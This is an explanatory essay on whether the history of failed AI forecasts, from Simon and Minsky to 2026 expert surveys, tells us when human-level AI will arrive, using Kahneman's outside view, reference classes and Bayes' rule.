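# Can a history of failed forecasts tell us whether AI is achievable? Optimism, caution and the choice of reference class

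## What is the question, and what does the joke about God have to do with it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or writing software. The field dates from the 1950s, and from the start some of its researchers forecast when a machine would match humans at every kind of mental work. The early dates passed without such a machine. Forecasters still give dates today, and can cite far more capable machines as evidence. Anyone who hears such a forecast can examine the reasons behind it or look at how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out. Often the reasons look good despite a poor record, and people who study the matter disagree about how much the record should then count.

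By the early 1980s, people were joking about the gap between promise and result in AI. Perlis (1982) included this remark in *Epigrams on Programming*, a list of more than a hundred one-liners published in the journal *SIGPLAN Notices*: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God."

Alan Perlis knew the people he was teasing. He received the first Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1966, and became the first head of Carnegie's graduate department of computer science before moving to Yale in 1971, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Alan J. Perlis*. He researched programming languages rather than AI, but two of AI's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were his colleagues at Carnegie, and the three wrote a letter to *Science* together in 1967.

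Perlis did not explain the joke, but it can be read in two ways, both about how hard it is to build intelligence. He most likely meant that someone who has spent a year trying, with little success, gains new respect for the ordinary human mind and starts to suspect that a creator made it. He may also have meant that a project going so badly needs a miracle.

Other entries in the list have the same tone. One reads, "When we write programs that 'learn', it turns out we do and they don't." Another reads, "We are on the verge: Today our program proved Fermat's next-to-last theorem!" Fermat's last theorem was then a famous unsolved problem, more than three centuries old. There is no next-to-last theorem, and the joke is aimed at researchers who announce a breakthrough after getting a result nobody needed. Perlis had already used the line about learning in a 1981 talk, shortly after recalling Simon's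 failed forecast of a computer chess champion in the 1960s. In that talk, which *Alan J. Perlis* reprints, he also offered a diagnosis: computer scientists had easily mastered syntax, the form of expressions, but had found semantics, their meaning, tremendously difficult.

AI's own leaders had become more cautious too. In 1967, Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected most of the AI problem to be solved within a generation. By 1982, he was calling it "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken" (American Heritage, 2001).

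### Possible, reachable, and due by a date

Whether Perlis's line is an argument that AI cannot be done depends on what "AI can be done" means. Enthusiasts and sceptics both tend to conflate three meanings of the phrase: that AI is possible in principle, that known methods can reach it, and that it will arrive by a given date.

Perlis's colleagues Newell and Simon (1976) gave one of the clearest statements of the possibility claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. An ordinary computer is one example. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", meaning action of the same scope as human action. "Necessary" means that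 anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system could be organised in some way that makes it generally intelligent.

Newell and Simon presented this bold claim as an empirical one that could prove false. But it includes no date, and it doesn't specify what the right organisation is or how anyone would find it. People who dislike the talk of symbols can still accept that machine intelligence is possible, because human brains are physical objects and they are intelligent, so at least one arrangement of matter produces intelligence. Anyone who denies that a machine could ever be intelligent has to identify something in the brain that no machine could have or imitate.

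Doubts about known methods are more common, and someone can hold them without doubting that AI is achievable. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers. TechSpot reported that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. Their answer was about one route and the methods of the time, and what counts as a "known method" changes every few years. A researcher who said in 1982 that the programs of the day would never lead to human-level AI could be right about those programs and still see others succeed.

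The claim about dates requires the most to be true. For AI to arrive by 1985, or by 2040, it has to be possible, someone has to have a working method or find one in time, and the money and effort have to last until the work is done. A forecast can therefore get the date wrong even if AI is possible, and even if the forecaster's favourite method is the right one but slow.

Perlis's joke describes how a year of work on AI feels with the tools available, so it bears on methods and, through them, on when AI might arrive. How well that feeling predicts eventual success is a separate question, which the history of other technologies is some help in answering. The joke has little to do with whether AI is possible. Elsewhere in the list, Perlis called the most important computer "the one that rages in our skulls" and wrote of its search for a "satisfactory external emulator". This suggests that he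 saw the brain as a computer still lacking an emulator, and did not mean that only God can make a mind.

### The textbook that took eight years

Competent people who know their own project well can still be badly wrong about when it will end. The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) used it in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* to explain why plans run late, and Kahneman tells it at more length in *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

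In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. The team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of finished chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

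Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and the team's expert on curricula, whether he could think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and how they had fared from the same stage onward. Fox could think of several, and about 40% of them had never finished. The rest had all taken between seven and ten years, as far as he could recall. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skill and resources, Fox said it was slightly below average. Fox's own written estimate, like everyone else's, had been about two years. He had known the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast.

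The team argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left the country and the Ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of forecasting used in that room. The *inside view* is a forecast from the details of the case: the plan, the foreseeable obstacles and the progress so far. The *outside view* is a forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases, without regard to those details. The past cases are the *reference class*, in this instance other teams that wrote a curriculum from scratch. An outcome's *base rate* is how often it occurred within the class.

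A base rate always belongs to a particular outcome. Of the comparable teams Fox recalled, about 60% finished, but none did so within two and a half years. This gave his own team mild encouragement that it would finish its book and strong reason to doubt that it would finish on time. The team did finish, more than five years late. The difference between being possible and arriving by a given date is just as wide for AI.

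The outside view starts with the base rate, and details can then raise or lower the estimate. Kahneman compares this with guessing a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city, but it goes up if her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Fox's "below average" was such a detail, and it made a grim forecast slightly worse.

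The team's own estimates were so far off because its members had extrapolated from the two chapters they had written, which were easier than the rest and dated from when enthusiasm was highest. They had also left no room for problems that nobody could list in advance, which turned out to include divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials. Each was unlikely by itself, but over a long project there is time for many unlikely things to happen.

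The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It rests on one man's memory of a handful of teams, and Kahneman says that the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome was "surely a fluke". Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, admitted that after so many tellings he could not be sure whether he remembered the event or the story, though the figures agree across versions. His general case for the outside view is that, with a well-chosen reference class, it gives a rough idea of the answer and can show that an inside view is not even close.

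The forecast depends heavily on how well the reference class is chosen. Kahneman granted in the same talk that finding the right class is often difficult, and that the curriculum was an easy case because the obvious comparison was with other curricula. AI has no such obvious comparison, because nobody has yet finished a human-level AI and there are no completed projects to time. A forecaster has to use other cases, perhaps earlier AI forecasts or other ambitious technologies. Different choices give very different base rates.

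The term "outside view" can also mislead. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* points out that some writers use it to mean giving weight to what other people think, which is not Kahneman's sense. A forecaster can defer to many experts who, like Fox with his slip of paper, are all taking the inside view.

### What exists now, and what people are still forecasting

In December 2026 the leading AI systems hold fluent conversations, write most of the code at the companies that make them, and work for long stretches without supervision. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos reached 80% success on tasks of about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).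 As of April 20, the longest tasks completed at that success rate had been an hour and a half. Language models even did most of the drafting for a review of AI forecasting from the policy research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), with humans directing and fact-checking the work.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has not arrived. The term usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but definitions vary, and the differences matter. Sarma and colleagues count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as a human. Surveys of AI researchers ask instead about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. In the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues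 review, the median answer for HLMI was 2047. The same survey also asked about the full automation of labor, which requires employers to put the machines to work, and the median answer was 2116. A reader who took both answers as forecasts of AGI would find a 69-year gap between forecasts from the same group of experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition of AGI in a more recent poll. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If it does happen, the median expert's central year was 2050, with a one-in-four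 chance by 2039. The superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, and their central year was 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easily dropped when they are quoted. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance is roughly 40% by 2050. The same method gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate questions. The other 20%, the chance of no agreed AGI before 2100, can cover people who think it is impossible, people who think it will be very slow, and people who expect the panel to keep disagreeing about whether it has arrived. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

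Informed estimates of when AI will arrive range from the late 2020s to the next century, so a person can go wrong by being too quick to believe a forecast or too quick to dismiss it. Kahneman's team was too quick to believe when it inferred a finish date from real progress and a sensible plan, and its members worked for years on a book that nobody used. The same mistake about AI would cost far more money, and governments might reorganize schools or labor law around machines that do not arrive for decades.

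Dismissing forecasts of early AGI is also risky. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the company leaders are right, governments would have to compress their preparations radically, or events might overtake them. They add that defence planners prepare for contingencies they consider improbable, so a government can get ready for early AGI without being convinced that it is coming. That is fair, but a planner with a limited budget still has to know whether the chance is nearer 2% or 40%. It is also tempting to extrapolate from a failure that everyone can see. Perlis's remark that programs do not learn was reasonable about the programs he knew, but engineers now build nearly every leading system by training it on data, so anyone who took the joke as a forecast would have been badly wrong.

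## What did early AI researchers predict, and what happened?

The failed chess forecast that Perlis recalled in 1981 comes from a lecture that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in 1957. Simon wrote the lecture with Allen Newell, and it contains the best-known forecasts of AI's first years. In full, the early forecasts are more mixed than the line or two that writers usually quote to show that AI researchers have always promised too much. Some came true decades late, some had no date, and a journalist may have made up the most extravagant one.

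Alan Turing gave a date even before Simon. In 1950 he proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a person in typed conversation, and predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the two apart after five minutes. The prediction failed. A former judge of an annual contest of this kind wrote in American Heritage that he always knew within a couple of questions which of his partners were machines. Language models reached Turing's mark in the 2020s, about a quarter of a century late.

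### Simon's ten years

Simon told his audience that computers had so far handled "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. He said most of an executive's decisions are not like that, but he and his colleagues now had the beginnings of a theory of heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search when no procedure guarantees an answer. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his examples. With Newell and J. C. Shaw, he had written a program that discovered proofs of theorems. Other researchers had programs that could tell an O from an A, play a fair game of checkers, design small electric motors or compose counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. He admitted that successful programs were "still very few".

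On that basis he predicted that by 1967 a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

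The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The theorem prediction is harder to date, because people disagree about which theorems are important and how much of the work the computer has to do. If computer-assisted proofs count, it came true in 1976, nine years late, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They planned the proof themselves and used a computer to check more cases than people could check by hand. If the computer has to find the proof, the prediction came true decades later.

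Nobody can score the music prediction properly, because Simon didn't specify how many critics had to agree, and he said in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. The psychology prediction failed. Some psychologists write their theories as programs, but most never did.

In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. His verdict is defensible if the predictions are judged only on the direction of change, but very hard to defend if they are also judged on their ten-year deadline.

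Early researchers also misjudged what a computer's win at chess would mean. According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, many believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. The computer that finally won did not have general intelligence. American Heritage noted a few years later that most people concluded only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. A person in 1957 who correctly guessed the year of the match could still have been badly wrong about AGI.

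Simon also said in 1957 that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, and he takes Simon to have meant the next few decades. If so, Simon was too early, but he gave no year against which to check the forecast.

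Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." Retellings sometimes move the deadline to 1985. Muehlhauser argues that in context this may not have been a forecast of anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These included manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

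That defence is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage concerns which jobs each party does *relatively* better, so people can keep it in a job that machines can also do. Simon drew this distinction himself. He predicted that machines would be technologically capable of any work, but that people would still do some of it for economic reasons. The technological prediction failed outright in 1980, and machines still can't do every job in 2026. His economic prediction, about which work would stay human longest, looks rather good.

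### Good, Minsky and McCarthy

The British mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good published at least four forecasts, all of which Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. This assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over the problems of science. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the century ended. In 1970 he predicted that machine for 1994, plus or minus ten years.

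All four predictions failed, since no such machine existed by 2004, the last year in any of his ranges. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, he also postponed his central estimate by sixteen years.

Good based his argument on evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine that matched a small lizard, after which engineers could match a baby at many times the expense and a Newton for a little more. This may or may not be the right order of difficulties, but the argument gives no estimate of how long it would take to match a lizard. Good's date of 1978 did not come from the argument, and he called it a guess. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists it among the predictions that rest only on the forecaster's feelings.

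Marvin Minsky was more careful in 1961 than his reputation suggests. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said, in his early thirties. They had not done so when he died in 2016, but because he said "may", he hadn't made a definite forecast. In 1967 he made one without that hedge, saying he was convinced that within a generation machines would be able to enter all but a few "compartments of intellect". By the 1990s, a generation later, that forecast had plainly failed. It describes 2026 much better, though still not accurately.

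In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months after that, Minsky said, its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this timetable a little wishful and suggested fifteen years instead.

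Both deadlines passed without such a machine, so the forecast failed, but it is doubtful that Minsky made it. He denied it vehemently when the article appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also points out verifiable errors in the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine that could explore the moon for months without guidance, when the real one could barely travel down a straight corridor.

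Minsky later said that in 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the Stanford AI laboratory, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. McCarthy did talk this way in the early 1970s. By 1972 he was estimating five to five hundred years, because he thought researchers had probably not even identified the fundamental problems yet. In 1977 he told a reporter that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

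No one can prove McCarthy's range wrong until the 2470s, which makes it useless for planning, but it was an honest statement of what he knew. He seems to have arrived at it through disappointment. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If he expected to reach that goal, he had been proved wrong by 1973. In 2006 he said that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, had fallen short of his hopes because "AI is harder than we thought."

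### People who were not convinced

Most early publications on AI contain no forecast. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than optimists like Simon and Minsky, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. Some well-known doubters did record their views.

At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of the programs of the day. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and "almost completely false". Minsky offered some bets. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. The 704 was a room-sized computer of the 1950s, and a 2015 smartphone does arithmetic nearly three million times faster. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets"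 but asked how long they would have to wait.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organize the Dartmouth workshop, spoke at the same event. He thought a computer could imitate a brain in principle, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation needed a different kind of computer, in which many components share each function and no single part has an easily described job. This description fits the artificial neural networks behind today's AI fairly well. But in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from research on such networks for a decade or two, since the simulated ones had a few thousand cells at most. He gave no date for human-level AI and thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

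The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest critique in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people rely on context and unconscious processes to understand language and recognize objects, and that the programs of the day had nothing comparable. He also argued from the field's history, writing that work on AI kept going through the same stages of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. This second argument took an outside view, with the first decade of AI projects as its reference class.

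Muehlhauser, who read both Dreyfus and his critics, judges that the report was largely correct about the approaches of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and when they did, they often misrepresented it. Dreyfus's wording made this easy, because he would write that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one running the kind of program people then wrote. Taken literally, he was denying that AI was possible, though he meant only to reject the known methods.

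Sceptics could also reason badly. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. He never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains.

Muehlhauser has tried to guess whether he would have known at the time which sceptics to trust. He thinks he might well have come to share the optimism if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to optimists, but that with more than forty hours his views would probably have been close to those of Shannon and Pierce. He wrote that knowing how the next fifty years had gone, and he admits that he can't read Dreyfus as a reader in 1965 would have.

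### The 1972 survey and the winters

The only poll of AI researchers from this period shows that by 1972 many of them had given up on early dates. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, wrote that there was no objective basis for such a forecast and that all anyone could do was record samples of opinion.

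The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that this was further ahead than the median in almost every later survey, which was usually thirty to forty years. The questionnaire seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so some respondents who meant thirty-five may have rounded up. In 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still come true. 2022 has now passed without AGI, so 59% of the respondents predicted it too early, though the rest may still be right.

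Firschein, Fischler and colleagues took a similar view in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), which began from the premise that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

Funding also fell. In 1966 an advisory committee told the US government that useful machine translation of scientific text was not imminent, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural networks shrank to almost nothing. Funders had good evidence against the networks that existed then, but they took it as evidence against the whole approach. Researchers later built far larger networks with more layers, and these became the basis of modern AI.

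Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge authority on fluid dynamics, to review the field. He stressed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems fail on realistic ones. The council published his survey with replies from other scientists, including Michie, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

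Historians often call this the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse, but they disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who wrote a history of the field, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The historians Muehlhauser read do agree that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had grown wary of promising it.

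The boom came from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. One called R1 configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

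The excitement about AI in the 1980s was about products that would sell, so people who cite the decade as another failed forecast of human-level AI are mostly mistaken. The collection of forecasts discussed below includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three came from projecting when computers would match the brain's processing power, and had little to do with expert systems.

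Older researchers tried to lower expectations. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that when money had been scarce, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another great disappointment. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel of senior AI scientists, near the peak of the boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that expectations were too high and that researchers had to discipline themselves and educate the public to avoid disaster. They did not avoid it, and many of the decade's industrial applications failed, as *American Heritage* recounts. In 1989 the Pentagon abandoned a "smart truck" meant to drive itself around a battlefield.

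### Counting the forecasts

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each timeline to a single year, using either the midpoint of the forecaster's range or the year by which the forecaster thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

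He and Kaj Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they examined them. Research on expert judgment shows that people forecast best when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting the first human-level AI has neither advantage. Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so many of them had to be wrong by decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. According to the first, the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. If the law were true, older forecasters should also expect AI sooner. But in the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edited version of the same data from AI Impacts, a project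 that studies AI forecasting, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time is −0.017, which is practically zero.

The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, held up better than the first. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert, which makes 34 of 95, or a little over a third. The usual cynical explanation is that forecasters pick a date close enough to be exciting but too distant to embarrass them soon. Sincere forecasters might also cluster there, and we can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

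Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had columns for how each person had reached a prediction, but none for who was an expert. One of these columns, "expert authority", had 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts. It seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including Good and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

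Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did. The groups are small, but they no longer look alike:

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and futurists expect AI soonest, and people outside these fields expect it latest. The new figures suggest that people who believe AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so a poll of AGI researchers will lean toward early dates whatever the evidence. The figures don't show that any group is more accurate.

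Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set with 15 predictions that had already failed, found them much alike, and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that this comparison is flawed because only forecasts with short deadlines have had time to fail. Comparing forecasts from before and after 2000 avoids the problem, and forecasters in both periods also predicted similar waits for AI. But most of those forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so they could hardly have differed much.

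The early predictions that AI Impacts collected were optimistic, but there are few of them. After removing duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, and adding a few missing predictions, AI Impacts had 65, six of them from before 1980. All six expected AI in less than thirty years, the median for the full set, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The 1972 survey had about ten times as many respondents, and their median was fifty years. It came after fifteen years of slow progress, so it doesn't prove that researchers were cautious in 1957, but it is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought by the 1970s than six public statements.

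Muehlhauser found that the 65 predictions come from a narrow set of people. Five are by the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 are by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 come from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the total. The researchers who searched for the predictions worked for an institute with close ties to the futurists, and Kruel published most of his interviews on a website the institute had created. People with contacts among mainstream machine-learning researchers might have assembled quite a different list.

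Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and thinks later writers commonly exaggerate how much there was even then. His case for exaggeration is strong for the *Life* quotation and weaker for Simon's twenty-year forecast. Simon, Good and Minsky did expect too much too soon, but a few bold, widely repeated forecasts are a poor sample of what the whole field believed.

People who volunteer a forecast in public also tend to name earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts estimates the gap at around a decade, based on a rough comparison in which about half the surveys gave later dates than the public forecasts and the rest gave similar ones. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) attributes less than a decade of optimism to the tendency to publish more exciting dates, and around two decades to asking people who chose the field because they were hopeful about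 it.

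## What does a record of failed forecasts prove?

People who distrust forecasts of AGI often argue from the record. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have forecast human-level AI by particular dates.
2. Every one of those dates that has come has passed without it.
3. Today's forecasts are of the same kind.
4. So today's forecasts are probably wrong too.

Steps 1 and 2 are true, although critics tend to quote the boldest dates, and forecasts for distant years can't have failed yet. Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Many people also go beyond step 4 and conclude that AI is far away or impossible. That doesn't follow, because a forecast of 2030 is wrong whether AI arrives in 2033 or never.

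A missed date has several possible explanations. Forecasters may tend to predict dates that are too early, in which case readers should add some years to their forecasts. The problem may have turned out harder than it looked, as McCarthy came to think, in which case readers need to know whether researchers have since found and removed the hidden difficulties. Or the goal may be unachievable, in which case no date is worth giving. Simon's missed deadline of 1967 is consistent with all of these explanations. We need other evidence to choose between them, such as what stopped the work, how much of it succeeded, and whether anything in nature rules the goal out.

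### When a forecast is worth hearing

How far a forecast should move a listener depends on how often forecasters say the same thing when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds: a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the formula:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

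The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 3, from 1:4 to 3:4. That is a 43% chance of illness, so the patient is still probably healthy.

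An expert's announcement that AI is coming soon works like the test. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% chance that AI is near, meaning within twenty years, say. Suppose also that experts say "soon" 90% of the time when it is near and 60% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 1.5 to 9, and the chance rises to about 14%. If experts say "soon" 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The percentages are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the experts' habits:

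| Experts say "soon" when AI is near | Experts say "soon" when it is far | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AI is near, after hearing "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 7% |

A poor record usually moves a listener from the top row toward the middle one, where the forecast carries no information and the listener relies on the other evidence. The forecast does not become evidence for the opposite. A man who predicts rain every morning will often be wrong, but his predicting rain again is no reason to expect a dry day.

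"Soon" counts against AI being near only in the bottom row, where experts say it *more* often when AI is far away than when it is near. This could happen because researchers with few results to show may have the greatest need to promise some, which fits Patrick Winston's complaint that scarce money had locked the field into exaggeration. People who have not yet met the obstacles may also make the boldest forecasts. But a long list of failed forecasts can't show that experts follow this pattern. The forecasts all date from years when AI was far off, so they help to estimate how often experts say "soon" in such years. They give no direct information about how often experts would say it if AI were twenty years away, so anyone who needs that number has to assume it or estimate it from other technologies.

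Even the false-alarm rate depends on whose forecasts are counted. In Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists expected human-level AI within twenty years. If the false-alarm rate is 27% instead of 60%, and the chance of hearing "soon" when AI is near is still assumed to be 90%, then hearing one of them say "soon" would raise the listener's probability that AI is near from 10% to 27%. AI Impacts collected six public forecasts from before 1980, and all of them gave dates less than thirty years ahead. A listener who took those six as typical would put the false-alarm rate close to 100% and learn almost nothing from another such forecast.

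A listener also cannot simply multiply the ratios when many experts agree. Ten forecasts with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 10% to 86% if the experts had reached their views independently. But people in one field read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations, so the tenth forecast may add almost no evidence to the first.

### Who forecasts, and which forecasts survive

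Hopeful people may be more likely to become experts, and early dates may be more likely to be published, which would explain the gap between the survey and the public statements. People who chose the field because they were hopeful did not get that hope from their expertise. Critics are also selective, because confident predictions that failed are more fun to repeat than vague ones.

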